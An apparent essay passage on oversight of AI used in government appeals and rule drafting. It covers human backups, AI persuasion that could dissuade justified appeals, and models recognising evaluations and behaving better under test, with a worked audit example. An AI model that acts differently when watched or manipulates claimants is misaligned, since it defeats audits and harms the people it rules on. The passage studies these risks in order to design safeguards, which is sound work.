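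The agency could guard against this by having people decide a random tenth of all appeals from start to finish, without seeing what the AI would have done. This would also show how far the AI's rulings differ from people's. It would take 20 officials in this example, which is enough to preserve the skill but far too few to take over quickly. The agency would therefore also need a backup plan, such as a second supplier, retired officials who agree to return, or a rule that payments continue while appeals wait. These measures would use up part of the savings that made the AI attractive, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them after a few years without problems.

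Switching off the drafting AI is easier in one way, because no claimants are left waiting. But the rules it wrote stay in force. If it has written hundreds of interlocking rules over a decade, officials who want to change one may need the AI to tell them what else would be affected. Danaher warns of this kind of gradual change, in which governments move from algorithms that people can follow to ones they can't. A legislature could slow this change by having its own staff explain each rule, without the AI's help, before a vote.

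### An AI that can argue for itself

Unlike a traffic light, an AI that governs could plausibly win some of its acceptance by persuading people that its decisions are fair. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither task is much like telling someone that they have lost a benefit, so the effect there could be smaller.

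An agency could end up with an appeals AI that talks people out of justified appeals without anyone intending it. Suppose the agency judges versions of the AI by how satisfied claimants are and how few of them appeal further. A version that makes fewer mistakes would do well on both measures, but so would one that is better at dissuading people from justified appeals. In the survey experiments, a letter citing "applicable regulations" seemed fairer even though it explained nothing, and a capable model could write far more persuasive letters.

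This is a particular problem for Abiri's approach, which focuses on perceived legitimacy. Abiri offers social media as proof that a system can perform well and still lack perceived legitimacy, but the example is weak because many critics of the platforms thought they were performing badly. Toronto's speed cameras would be a better example. The larger problem is that a sufficiently persuasive AI could create perceived legitimacy by itself, and Abiri's approach gives no clear way to tell whether the system has earned it. Abiri does insist that appeals must be able to change results, which helps. Lazar's account addresses the problem more directly because it requires a justified understanding of how power is being used, not just a feeling of understanding.

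Persuasion by an AI can be acceptable, since human officials also defend their decisions and a good explanation doesn't harm the claimant who accepts it. A fair test is whether people still accept the decision after someone independent presents the best case against it. For appeals, that could mean giving every losing claimant a free adviser, human or AI, who is independent of the agency. The agency should also measure errors by rehearing a random sample of refusals, including those where the claimant seemed content.

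The drafting AI has more opportunity to persuade, because it could write the rule, the leaflet explaining it and the minister's answers to critics. Coglianese and Lehr imagined software that reads and summarizes public comments on a proposed rule. If the drafting AI did this too, legislators would learn what people think of the draft from the system that wrote it. A government can prevent this fairly easily by having somebody else write the summary and publishing the original comments.

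A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen's cars did this with emissions tests, but only because people had programmed them to. A language model can recognize a test without anyone intending it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but it might, which makes a good record harder to interpret.

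Suppose an auditor gives the appeals AI 500 invented cases and finds no unfair refusals. If real cases are similar, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unfair refusals is below 0.6%, which is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Now suppose the model recognized 400 of the cases as tests and behaved better in those than it would in real cases. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it handles real cases, and they support a limit of about 3%. The auditor usually can't tell which cases the model didn't recognize as tests, or whether there were any.

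Checking real rulings after the fact avoids much of this, because real cases have no artificial features for the AI to detect. If the auditor picks cases at random, and only after the AI has ruled, the AI can't take extra care with just the audited ones. The appeals AI would produce tens of thousands of rulings a year, but the drafting AI might produce only a dozen rules, each on a different subject, so its record would provide little evidence for years. Legislators would have to judge each draft on its merits and would need staff who can do that without asking the AI.
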